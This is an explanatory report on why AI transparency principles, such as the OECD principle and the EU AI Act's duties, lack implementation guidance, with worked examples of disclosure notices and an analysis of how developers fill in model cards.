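# Why AI transparency principles lack implementation guidance, and what practical approaches exist

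## What transparency principles ask for and where they stop

Transparency in artificial intelligence (AI) means giving a particular audience information about an AI system that they can use for a particular purpose, such as choosing between products or disputing a decision. Governments, standards bodies and companies nearly all list it among their AI principles, usually next to fairness, safety and accountability. They agree much less about who should provide the information, who should receive it, and what it should contain.

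People use "transparency" to mean at least three different things. Documentation is written material about a system as a whole, covering its intended purpose, training data, test results and failures. Notice means telling people that an AI system is in use. Explanation is an account of why a system produced a particular output or decision. An organisation can do any of these without the others. A bank could publish forty pages on its scoring model without telling a customer that the model scored her, and a customer who does know may still have no idea why her score was low. A disclosure is any single item of information, of any of these kinds, that an organisation publishes or hands over.

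The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, supplies the usual names for the organisations involved. A provider develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market. A deployer, such as a hospital, employer or ministry, uses the system in its own work. The Act also singles out high-risk systems, whose uses the law lists for stricter duties, such as hiring or credit scoring, and general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and go into many products.

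### Who needs to know what

Suppose a supermarket chain buys a program that ranks job applications. The software company is the provider, the chain is the deployer, and a recruiter at the chain is the user. The affected person is the applicant, whose application is ranked but who doesn't use the program.

The recruiter needs to know whether the difference between scores of 71 and 68 means anything, and whether the program garbles scanned CVs. The chain's managers have to decide whether to buy the program and how to supervise it, so they need error rates for applicants like theirs and a warning when an update changes the rankings. Little of this helps the applicant, who needs to know that a program ranked her, what counted against her (perhaps a two-year gap in employment) and whom to ask for a second look. A regulator checking for discrimination needs the provider's test records and the chain's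 logs, including material the company would call a trade secret. A researcher studying whether such programs shut older people out of shop work needs comparable figures from many employers, since even a complete file from one chain would not be much use.

Official texts differ in which audiences they name for transparency information. *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, by Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues, compares seven standards, guidelines and laws on 24 criteria. At least two team members rated each document, and a larger group settled disagreements. All seven call for fitting information to its audience, and all include end users. All but one mention affected people who do not operate the system. Only four name testers and auditors, and only the AI Act and a German technical specification, VDE SPEC 90012, clearly name regulators. The team concluded that no two of the seven define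 transparency in fully compatible ways.

### The OECD principle

The best-known principle comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries that adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI in 2019. The current version, in the OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, covers notice and explanation as well as general information about systems. It has four aims: that people broadly understand AI systems, that they know when they are dealing with one (including at work), that those affected by an output can understand it, and that those it harms can challenge it. Most of the wording leaves a choice to whoever makes the disclosure:

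- "AI Actors" covers both the software company and the supermarket chain. Neither can tell from the phrase which of them owes the applicant her explanation.
- "should commit to" calls for a commitment. There is no deadline for acting on it and no penalty for failing to.
- "meaningful information" depends on the reader. The applicant and the regulator would want different things, and the organisation gets to pick whose meaning counts.
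- "appropriate to the context" suggests that hiring calls for more than film recommendations do, but the principle has no scale of contexts and no minimum for any of them.
- "consistent with the state of art" ties the information to what is technically possible. A company whose model nobody can yet explain well would seem to owe less than one with a simple points table.
- "where feasible and useful" governs the information about how an output came about. Someone has to judge feasibility and usefulness, and in practice that will be the organisation itself.
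- "and/or" joins the items in that same clause (sources of data, factors, processes, logic), so that one of them might do.

The firmest requirement is to notify people that they are interacting with AI, but the OECD's published rationale makes disclosure proportionate to the importance of the interaction and adds that the spread of AI may make it less desirable or feasible in some cases. Disclosure generally doesn't extend to source code or proprietary datasets. The OECD also rightly warns that explainability can reduce accuracy, privacy or security, and can be a heavy burden on small firms. The closest it comes to an instruction is a list, introduced with the words "may consider", of what an explanation might contain, such as the main factors in a decision or the reason a similar-looking case came out differently.

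One supermarket chain could therefore mention automated tools on its careers page, while a rival sent every rejected applicant the factors that counted most and a phone number, and both could say they follow the principle. The first chain would have more trouble meeting the clause on challenging an output, which isn't qualified by "where feasible", but the OECD assigns no one to check.

The 2019 wording was more specific about challenging a decision. As Sebastião and Dias (2025) quote it in *AI Transparency*, it based the challenge on "plain and easy-to-understand information on the factors, and the logic" behind the decision. The current text lists more things to disclose, but only "where feasible and useful", and its clause on challenges calls only for information that makes a challenge possible. But governments wrote the principle for every use of AI, from spam filters to medical diagnosis,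 and wording precise enough for one would not suit the other.

### Four documents compared

The OECD's Recommendation is one of four texts that Sebastião and Dias, who work at the University of Lisbon, examined to see how policymakers treat transparency. The others were China's Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of 2017, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights that the White House issued in 2022, and the AI Act. The method was frame analysis, which looks at the aspects of an issue that a text's writers select and put forward. From the academic literature the two researchers drew five frames:

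1. understandability and explainability
2. accountability and governance
3. user awareness and communication
4. documentation and access to information
5. ethical and legal compliance

The first, third and fourth correspond roughly to explanation, notice and documentation. The second and fifth have more to do with the purpose of transparency, which is to find someone responsible and check that they obey the rules.

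They used MAXQDA, a program for coding texts, to search for "transparency", "accountability", "responsibility" and variants of those words. They took each hit with the sentences on either side and sorted these passages by frame. They also coded whether the information concerned a system's results or the process behind them, and whether accountability was "soft", resting on recommendations and voluntary codes, or "hard", with legal sanctions or compensation.

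All five frames appear in the AI Act. China's plan calls for a system of traceability and accountability but does not explicitly address documentation or informing users. The Blueprint touches on most of the frames and emphasises explanation. The documents differ most on who has to act. China's plan implies that government is responsible, while the OECD's "AI Actors" could be almost anyone. Sebastião and Dias found that only the AI Act places transparency duties on named actors, the providers and deployers of high-risk systems, with national authorities to enforce them. They conclude that the documents offer "limited concrete guidance" on what transparency involves in different applications. They propose an international framework with mandatory technical standards and enforcement powers, though they expect geopolitical rivalry to hinder this. They also call for research on how organisations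 put the requirements into practice.

The finding about named actors mostly holds. The Blueprint does address "designers, developers, and deployers" and asks them to identify the organisation responsible for a system, but it does not divide the work among the three.

A study of four texts supports only limited conclusions. Sebastião and Dias chose theirs for influence and geographical spread, and acknowledge leaving out the many guidelines from companies, research institutes and non-governmental organisations. The four are also different kinds of document. The Recommendation is 11 pages long and the AI Act 376, and a recommendation cannot impose legal duties, so the contrast between them was almost guaranteed. The keyword search would miss a passage that used only "notice" or "informing" people. Some of the coding is also questionable. They call the OECD text binding in one place and non-binding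 in another, and they classify a sentence from Article 50 of the AI Act as soft accountability although the Article is binding law. They had planned to code whether information was "clear" or "fuzzy", which is closely relevant to vagueness, but dropped the category because they could not apply it consistently.

The comparison by Genovesi and colleagues gives some independent support. Their sample leaned towards Europe and included technical standards, which one might expect to be more precise, but they also found that definitions and requirements often stay vague. Neither team looked at what organisations do after reading the documents.

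### Duties in the AI Act

The AI Act goes furthest in specifying who owes what to whom. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and postponed the high-risk duties. The table lists the main transparency duties with their current dates, which also appear in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, and Annex I lists laws on products that may contain high-risk AI, such as medical devices.

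| Article | Who must act | What they owe | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Provider of a high-risk system | Technical documentation for authorities and certifying bodies | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 12 | Provider of a high-risk system | A system that can record event logs | Same dates |
| 13 | Provider of a high-risk system | Instructions for use, for the deployer | Same dates |
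| 26 | Deployer of an Annex III system | Notice to people whom the system helps to make decisions about | 2 December 2027 |
| 50 | Providers and deployers of chatbots and generative systems, among others | Notice of AI use; marks and labels on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for the marking duty on generative systems already on the market |
| 53 | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Documentation for authorities and for companies building on the model; a public summary of training data | 2 August 2025 |
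| 86 | Deployer of most Annex III systems | An explanation to a person whom a decision adversely affects | 2 August 2026, on paper |

Article 13 imposes a legal duty that is much more specific than the OECD principle, which has no comparable requirements. For the hiring program, the software company would have to give the supermarket chain a document containing the information listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*. This includes the program's intended purpose, its tested accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, known circumstances that could lower that accuracy, foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, human oversight measures, the program's expected lifetime and maintenance, and, where relevant, how to collect and read its logs.

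The Article still has some of the OECD's vagueness. It requires the system to be "sufficiently transparent", with an "appropriate" type and degree of transparency. The instructions must include results for specific groups of people only "when appropriate", yet those may be the figures the chain needs most if it wants to know whether the program marks down older applicants. The Article also does not say which accuracy metric to use. Genovesi and colleagues point out that the Act leaves concrete technical measures to separate standards.

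Those standards are late. The European Union cited this delay and the slow appointment of national authorities as its reasons for moving the Annex III duties from August 2026 to December 2027. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin to apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A hiring program that goes on sale in 2026 could therefore stay in use for years without Article 13 instructions.

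The Article 50 duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but providers of generative systems on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output as AI-generated. The law firm Goodwin, in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission adopted detailed guidelines on these duties on 20 July 2026, thirteen days before the duties took effect.

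The rejected applicant's own claim rests mainly on Article 86. She can ask the supermarket chain for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). Austria's social ministry, the Sozialministerium, says in its *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* that people often need such an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. The right applies only where no other EU law already provides it. A contributor to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, expects it to have limited practical effect beside the similar right in EU data protection law.

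The right applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, because the amendment postponed only certain sections of the Act and Article 86 is not in them. But the right covers decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that class a hiring program as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is hard to see how an applicant could use the right before then.

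## Why principles do not turn into instructions

Researchers and practitioners give several reasons why so few transparency principles come with instructions. "Transparency" covers several aims, and the right information to disclose depends on how people use a system. Often nobody is responsible for producing that information. Disclosure can cost a company money or invite a lawsuit, and technical standards take years to write. Some critics add that vague wording benefits the companies it applies to. The evidence is stronger for some of these reasons than for others, and more than one can be true.

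### One word for several aims

Laws that ask for transparency most often require disclosure, its least demanding form, according to *Transparency in Generative AI Systems* (Smith and Luka, 2026), a Google-funded playbook for managers from the University of California, Berkeley. Because "transparency" also covers documentation and explanation, a legislature can mandate a label on chatbots and seem to have dealt with transparency without requiring anyone to explain or reconsider a decision.

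In 2026 the Berkeley team asked 400 end users, developers and policymakers which kinds of information mattered most. End users prioritized citations, privacy information and signs of how confident a system was. Developers and policymakers gave more weight to training data, independent audits and effects on society. People don't always use the information they say they want, but a single list would probably not satisfy all three groups.

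How a system is used matters as much as who the reader is. Krook, Winter and colleagues (2024) drew on workshops in Bristol and Antwerp to write advice for small and medium-sized firms in *Transparency Regulation Toolkit for Responsible AI*. They suggest that a firm might need to show how a system performs for men and women to reduce gender bias in hiring, or provide local data on clinics and health outcomes to deal with unequal healthcare across regions. One participant said that a doctor who receives a scan marked as probable cancer needs to know much more than that AI assisted with it. Smith and Luka cite research in which more transparency improved people's understanding in finance but confused them in healthcare.

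These differences help explain why the OECD principle is so general, but they don't explain why hospitals, landlords and employers didn't each get their own list.

### What practitioners report

Conditions inside companies are part of the reason. *AI Transparency in Practice* (Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky, 2023), a report for Mozilla, surveyed 52 people who build AI systems and interviewed seven more, all with experience of transparency work. Their main motive for that work was to debug models and make them more accurate. Legal compliance and audits ranked last among twelve motives. One interviewee said that management would enforce transparency only if it became mandatory. Of the 52 people surveyed, 31 could veto decisions about AI and 21 could only advise.

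Most of the information went to clients and colleagues. None of the 26 people who answered a question about regulators, journalists and campaign groups described a current way of informing them. The survey drew only one answer about people affected by a system's decisions, which was that they generally cannot debug the system. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky also asked how best to inform different audiences. One interviewee called this the "million dollar question", and half the participants skipped it.

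The builders also doubted explanation tools such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate which inputs mattered most to one output of a complex model. Of the 19 people who answered a question about such methods, 63% distrusted the results outright and the rest were sceptical or unsure. They complained of explanations that were misleading, hard to understand or wrong. A few interviewees preferred to build simpler models, such as linear ones, that an expert can inspect directly. A principle that calls for explanations "where feasible" gives little help to builders who doubt the tools for producing them.

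Some builders also had commercial reasons for withholding information. One worked on fraud detection and feared that explaining a blocked payment would teach fraudsters how to avoid the next block. Others worried about intellectual property. The fraud concern seems a fair objection to full public disclosure, but a company could still show a regulator its error rates.

Fourteen of 16 respondents said their organisations assessed the privacy implications of their models, but only about seven of 15 said they had assessed effects on individuals and society. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky find the privacy figure unsurprising because several countries have well-defined and prescriptive data protection rules. This suggests that companies carry out assessments when a law spells out what is required.

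Only 19 people finished the 48 questions, and they may have been the keenest. The study also recruited people who already worked on transparency, so the typical company at the time probably did less. The survey predates the AI Act, which has since added legal pressure, at least in Europe.

### Three gaps and the food label

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways even a detailed rule can fail. The paper is about training data, but its categories apply more widely.

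A specification gap is the difference between what a rule is meant to achieve and what it requires people to disclose. For example, a novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her book needs a way to look up that book. The disclosure laws that Shen and colleagues examine require only general descriptions of the data, so a developer could comply fully and she still wouldn't know.

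Companies must disclose more information than anyone checks for accuracy. Enforcement requires checking both that the required documents exist and that they are true. Checking whether they are true is especially hard for AI. A laboratory can measure the vitamin C in a carton of juice, but nobody can determine by querying a finished model whether the people whose data trained it consented.

An impact gap arises when information is disclosed but nobody acts differently because of it. Readers may not understand the information, as with US federal home loans, which come with 50 different disclosure forms. They may have no alternative, if every good model is trained on much the same web pages. Or the company may change its paperwork without changing the product. Shen and colleagues give the example of sesame. More US foods listed it as an ingredient after allergen labelling became compulsory,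 because over-reporting it is less risky for a company than missing a trace. People with the allergy then had more labels to read and fewer foods to choose from.

Advocates of AI documentation often model it on nutrition labels, so Shen and colleagues look at how well US food labels work. Citing the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling, they report that in 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for food labels, later stopped checking them by random sample. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained two court injunctions for misleading labels, in a market with hundreds of thousands of claims.

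The 48% comes from one sample taken more than thirty years ago and covers two vitamins, so it is weak evidence about calories, salt or today's labels. But without random checks it is hard to know whether labels have improved, and an AI regulator with no sampling programme would have the same problem.

Private lawsuits fill only part of the gap. US federal law gives competitors, but not shoppers, a right to sue over a false food label. In 2014 the Supreme Court allowed the juice company POM Wonderful's case against Coca-Cola over a pomegranate drink to go ahead, but a jury later found for Coca-Cola, so Shen and colleagues are wrong to write that POM sued successfully. They also see signs of stricter enforcement in Mexico, so the US record may not apply elsewhere.

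Legal risk can also give developers a reason not to disclose. A developer that admits to training on copyrighted books gives their authors evidence for a lawsuit. Shen and colleagues argue that a developer covered by AB 2013, California's law on training data, might rationally risk the penalty for non-disclosure to avoid a larger copyright claim. Their argument is based on incentives, not on a count of companies that have done this, but it is plausible wherever the penalty is small.

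### Article 13 and the standards behind it

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires the systems it covers to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately, but it doesn't specify how to measure this. The provider of a hiring system could show recruiters fifty scores and ask what each one means, but the Article doesn't require such a test or set a pass mark. Technical standards should supply much of the missing detail.

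Harmonised standards are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, once the Official Journal lists a standard, a provider who follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, and an authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise. The Commission requested standards in ten areas, including transparency and information for users.

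The European Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*. By 21 October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management for providers. It covers how a provider runs its own organisation, so a company still can't use it to word its instructions for use.

The transparency standard, prEN 18229-2, is still in development, according to a list from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the standard's scope as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market. The standard is not specific to any sector, so providers of hiring software and of tumour detectors would follow the same text. Someone would still have to work out which error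 rates a recruiter or a radiologist needs.

The drafting committee has also moved transparency between documents. An earlier Portail Qualité list put it in one document with logging and human oversight. In March 2026, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), still listed it with human oversight. The companion draft on logging went out for public enquiry, when national bodies and others can comment, on 28 May 2026, fifteen months after the due date in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*.

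Much of the delay comes from the way standards bodies work. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, notes that they need the agreement of many parties, and that the Commission specifically asked them to involve small firms and civil society. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two bodies responsible, decided to skip the final vote on drafts that do well at the enquiry stage. They then leave comments from the enquiry for the next version, so a patients' group could point out a serious omission and the first edition could still appear uncorrected. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), called for more openness about the process.

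Two international standards already exist. One of them, ISO/IEC 12792, became a European standard on 18 November 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025). It is a taxonomy, an organised list of defined terms. According to the abstract in *Information technology*, from the German standards institute DIN, it defines items of information about AI systems and relates them to the aims of different stakeholders, for any kind of organisation. A software company and its customer can use it to make sure they mean the same thing by an item, but they still have to decide which items to disclose and in how much detail.

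IEEE 7001, a standard from the engineers' association IEEE, covers autonomous systems such as robots and some software. It sets out testable levels of transparency for several groups, including users, safety certifiers and accident investigators. For users, a low level requires a manual with examples, while a higher one requires the system to explain what it has just done when asked. These levels are much closer to instructions than a phrase like "meaningful information". But the standard leaves the choice of level to whoever specifies or buys the system, and a hospital and a toy maker could reasonably choose different ones.

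Neither gives a provider the presumption of conformity under the AI Act. International standards also don't always fit the Act. For example, the European Commission says the goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001, which covers managing AI within an organisation, differ from the Act's.

Providers in Europe have so little guidance at the end of 2026 because the standards are late. That delay explains less about the lack of guidance before 2023, when the Commission had not yet formally requested standards, or in countries that never planned to have them.

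### Whether vagueness is deliberate or useful

The legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute, whom Shen and colleagues cite, argues that "transparency-washing" can serve large technology companies by giving an illusion of substantive change. One of Mozilla's respondents expected any information for the general public to be "unintelligible by choice". A company would understandably prefer a duty it can meet with a paragraph on its website. However, neither source provides evidence from the negotiations, such as drafts or lobbying records, to show that drafters chose vague words for that reason.

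Compromise may be an equally important reason that principles lack instructions. Governments with different laws and industries had to agree on the OECD principle, and a general phrase is easier to accept than a list of duties. Shen and colleagues quote a former FDA commissioner who also attributed food labels to lobbying, negotiation and compromise rather than disinterested science.

One argument for general principles is that they can outlast the technology. Smith and Luka warn that documentation and procedures written for one model may soon be out of date, because companies keep replacing and adjusting their models. If the OECD had required a ranked list of input factors in 2019, the rule would have suited credit scoring but made little sense for a chatbot that writes letters. A broad principle also lets health and banking regulators write different rules, and gives a product manager something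 to cite where no rule exists yet. Precise rules can also backfire, as the sesame labels show.

This defence works for the principle itself, but it doesn't justify leaving the more detailed rules unwritten, because it depends on somebody writing them.

### Five questions for a rental tool

A detailed rule can start from who will read a report and what decision it should inform. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) advises companies to settle both. Allison-Hope and Wallace come from corporate sustainability reporting and borrow its idea of material information, meaning information whose absence could change a reader's decision. Shen and colleagues' work on enforcement adds that someone must check compliance and that violations need a penalty.

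Take an invented letting agency that receives 180 applications for a one-bedroom flat. A program ranks them by income, credit record and rental history, and an agent phones the top ten. One applicant comes 64th because her credit file lists €640 of unpaid rent that a former flatmate owed. She and the agent need different documents:

| Question | Notice for a rejected applicant | Guide for the letting agent |
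|---|---|---|
| Who reads it? | The applicant, perhaps on a phone | The employee who decides whom to call |
| What decision does it serve? | Whether to correct an error, ask for a review or look elsewhere | How far to rely on the ranking |
| What is the least it must contain? | That a program ranked her; the facts that lowered her rank most and where they came from; whom to contact, and by when | What the score predicts; how often it is wrong, and for whom; which cases to check by hand |
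| Who checks it? | A housing regulator, by rerunning a sample of applications | The agency before it buys, using the provider's test records; later the regulator |
| What if it is missing or false? | The agency reviews the application and pays a fixed sum | The agency can cancel the contract; the regulator can fine the provider |

The applicant's notice can be three sentences long, but it should name the €640, the company that reported it and a phone number. It can leave out the model's design and training data, which might interest the regulator but wouldn't help her. The notice also has to arrive before the agency lets the flat, or she can only use it for her next application. It is easy to overlook this timing when writing a rule that lists only what the notice must contain.

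To check the notices, the regulator could take fifty old applications, remove the fact each notice gave as the reason, and run the program again. If an applicant's rank barely moves, the stated reason was probably wrong. Overlapping facts can hide each other's effect, and the provider would have to keep old versions of the program, but a small team could run the test. The regulator should penalize the provider for a program that gives false reasons and the agency for a notice it never sent. The penalty has to cost the agency more than the staff time it saves by not sending notices.

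The AI Act might not cover this tool. Annex III does not list private renting, although it could cover a program that assesses creditworthiness.

An agency that followed Smith and Luka's playbook would do well on the first three questions. It would add the tool to an inventory, classify it as high-risk and name someone to keep the documents current. It would also write a system card covering the tool's purpose, the people it affects, known risks, human oversight and ways to complain. For high-stakes decisions, the playbook recommends human review and, where possible, a way to reverse the outcome. These measures would probably help the applicant if the agency told her about them in time.

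The playbook gives less attention to checks and penalties. It is about managing a company, so the agency would mostly monitor itself and report to outsiders "where required". Smith and Luka present transparency largely as good business because it brings trust, sales and lower legal risk. This argument is stronger for customers who can go elsewhere than for someone competing with 179 others for a flat. Their case studies, including one on Google, mostly describe company programmes and include little about what readers did with the information.

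The toolkit by Krook and colleagues includes a similar case, a government system that sorts job seekers into groups to decide how much support each gets. The "simple solution" is a disclaimer that the system can be inaccurate or biased. From a disclaimer like that, the rental applicant would learn that rankings can be wrong, but not that hers was. The toolkit's "best practice" adds training, timely support and an appeal procedure, which comes much closer to the notice in the table. For a medical diagnosis case, Krook and colleagues suggest counterfactual methods, which involve changing one fact to see how the output changes. With these, the rental agency could tell the applicant that she would have come ninth without the €640.

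The toolkit refers firms to standards and certification bodies for outside checks. A certificate might reassure a landlord choosing between products, but only a law would give a housing regulator the right to see the agency's records.

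## Model cards, from public repositories to the largest developers

A letting agent who wants to know how often a ranking program is wrong, and for whom, needs something like a model card, a short document that accompanies a trained model and describes its intended use, test results and limits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the format after researchers had found that commercial face recognition systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. Buyers would rarely have learned of such errors from the models' documentation, if there was any.

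Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, later adopted model cards as its standard documentation. The largest developers publish longer documents called system cards, and US officials have applied the idea to predictive tools in hospitals.

### Nine sections and an invented example

Mitchell and colleagues wanted a card of one or two pages with nine sections. The table shows these sections filled in for an invented model that a bank uses to check whether a new customer's selfie matches her passport photo.

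| Section | What the developer should state | Entry for the invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built it and when, version, type, licence, contact address | Version 2.1, March 2026; a neural network that compares two faces |
| Intended use | Planned uses and users; uses to avoid | Opening bank accounts, with staff review of every rejection; not for searching crowds |
| Factors | People, equipment and surroundings that could affect performance, and which of these the developer tested | Age, skin tone, camera and lighting could all matter; tests covered age and skin tone |
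| Metrics | Measures of error, the reasons for choosing them, any cut-off score | Share of genuine customers rejected; a score of 0.80 or more counts as a match |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets, the reasons for choosing them, how the developer prepared them | 2,000 volunteers, each with a real passport and a new selfie |
| Training data | The same details where possible, otherwise at least the mix of groups | Licensed photos, not public; 9% show people aged 60 or over |
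| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | See the next table |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps to reduce them | A rejected customer may have to go without an account |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining gaps and further tests | The test included no impostors; try cheap phone cameras before use |

The supplier could truthfully advertise this model as 96% accurate, because it rejected only 80 of the 2,000 volunteers and all of them were genuine. The quantitative section splits the same 80 errors by group:

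| Group | Volunteers | Rejected | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2,000 | 80 | 4.0% |
| Under 60 | 1,600 | 40 | 2.5% |
| 60 and over | 400 | 40 | 10.0% |
| Lighter skin | 1,520 | 40 | 2.6% |
| Darker skin | 480 | 40 | 8.3% |
| Under 60, lighter skin | 1,200 | 24 | 2.0% |
| Under 60, darker skin | 400 | 16 | 4.0% |
| 60 and over, lighter skin | 320 | 16 | 5.0% |
| 60 and over, darker skin | 80 | 24 | 30.0% |

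The highest error rate for any single age group or skin tone is 10%. Only the last row shows that the model rejects nearly a third of older customers with darker skin. They make up 4% of the volunteers, so their results barely affect the overall error rate. Mitchell and colleagues call results for combined groups like this one intersectional. They also recommend confidence intervals, which matter here because the group has only 80 people. Its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 41%.

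If the bank lowered the 0.80 cut-off, it could reject fewer genuine customers but would let in more impostors. People affected by a system often care about different errors than the people who run it do, so Mitchell and colleagues suggest that developers publish all the main error rates and explain which they prioritized. The invented supplier didn't test its system on any impostors, and a bank worried about fraud would need to notice that in the last section of the card.

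The original paper includes cards for two real models. One detects smiles in photos of celebrities, and its "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. The other is a Google-owned tool that scores comments for toxicity. Its first version performed poorly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better, so a card for one version can badly mislead someone who uses another.

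The format is strict about test results but lets developers keep training data private. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)" and doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading results. They recommended outside audits alongside the cards. A bank that received the invented card would have to trust the supplier on all nine rows.

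### What developers fill in

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of how developers use model cards. Of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022, 32,111 (43%) had a card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The team searched the cards for keywords, such as "CO2" for environmental impact, to see which sections each contained.

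| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers described how they had trained a model, but few described how well it worked or where it failed. The evaluation sections tended to give results for a whole test set, like the 4.0% in the first row of the bank's table. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as "not intended for production". Such disclaimers may protect the developer, but they don't help users work out which inputs will cause trouble.

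Few model cards have an environmental section, and software generated most of these sections. Of the 639 that Liang and colleagues found, 542 matched the template of a tool that drafts part of a model's card while training the model. Developers seem more willing to include information when they don't have to collect it themselves.

The 2022 figures are old for a site that was doubling in size every 22 weeks. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 more recent cards and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs. Roughly 60% mentioned uses to avoid, and about 20% covered interpretability, or how well people can understand how the model reaches its outputs. The sample was small and the categories differed from those used in 2022, so the higher figures don't prove that cards have improved.

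Even long cards for popular models usually lack the results that the format was designed to show. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) selected 48 models from the 1,000 most popular on Hugging Face, each from a different organisation and with a card of at least 1,000 words. Of these cards, 44 had no intersectional results and 14 had no results for even a single factor. Forty-five gave no decision threshold, but this is less worrying because a model that generates text or images may not have one.

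A card can also have every heading and still leave out things a user needs. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compiled 43 requirements from 26 guidelines on AI ethics, three documentation formats, three studies of cards and ten model cards. All ten cards described the quality of the data, training or results, and six assessed the risks of using the model. They rarely covered security or privacy measures and largely overlooked explainability, user autonomy and fairness. Earlier studies had singled out five of the ten as good examples, so ordinary cards probably omit more.

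Puhlfürß and colleagues think the original format may be partly to blame, because it puts ethics near the end under a vague heading. They want to revise the format to cover all 43 requirements on their list. But that would turn a two-page card into a long form, and most developers already leave the short version unfinished.

A legal standard might give developers more reason to complete their documentation. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, graded the documentation of 39 models on 21 questions based on the AI Act. The average score was 26.9 out of 42. Apertus 70B, a Swiss model designed with the Act in mind, came first with 38. The same developer's smaller model, Apertus 8B, scored 32, only one point more than each of eight models from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

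### Adding cards to 42 models

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a card changes how much people use a model. They chose 42 popular models that had no card or a card of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee on the research team wrote new cards averaging about 600 words, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team uploaded 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and the other 16 the following week. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after, and tracked 92 similar models that got no new card.

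They first divided each model's downloads by its own earlier average, so that one very popular model wouldn't swamp the others. They then estimated the effect by a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (after − before, for models with new cards) − (after − before, for the comparison models)

If downloads rise by 5% across the whole site, both brackets go up by the same amount and the rise cancels out.

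In the batch of 16, downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant change. In the batch of 26, the new cards had no visible effect: downloads rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% for the comparison models. With so few models, chance could explain the difference between the batches. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. This isn't very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and a holiday should have reduced downloads of the comparison models too.

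Even a clear rise in downloads would not settle the most important question, which is whether readers understood the model better. A longer page might only have looked more professional or been easier to find. Some downloads also come from automated scripts that don't read the card. And a good card should sometimes discourage people from using a model. A bank with many older customers might see the 30% error rate and buy from someone else, which would count as a failure in this experiment.

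Shen and colleagues use the term "impact gap" for cases where people disclose information and nobody acts differently. Download figures can't show whether model cards have this problem. Researchers could test whether cards improve decisions by asking developers to choose a model for a particular job, showing the cards to half of them, and counting how many in each half pick an unsuitable one.

### Interactive cards and automatic ones

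Some researchers have tried to make cards easier to use. Mitchell and colleagues suggested a slider for the decision threshold, so the bank could move the cut-off from 0.80 to 0.75 and see how the error rates change. Crisan and colleagues then developed an interactive card in 2022. *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) credits that work with showing that such cards help users understand how a model behaves. Most cards on Hugging Face are still plain text pages.

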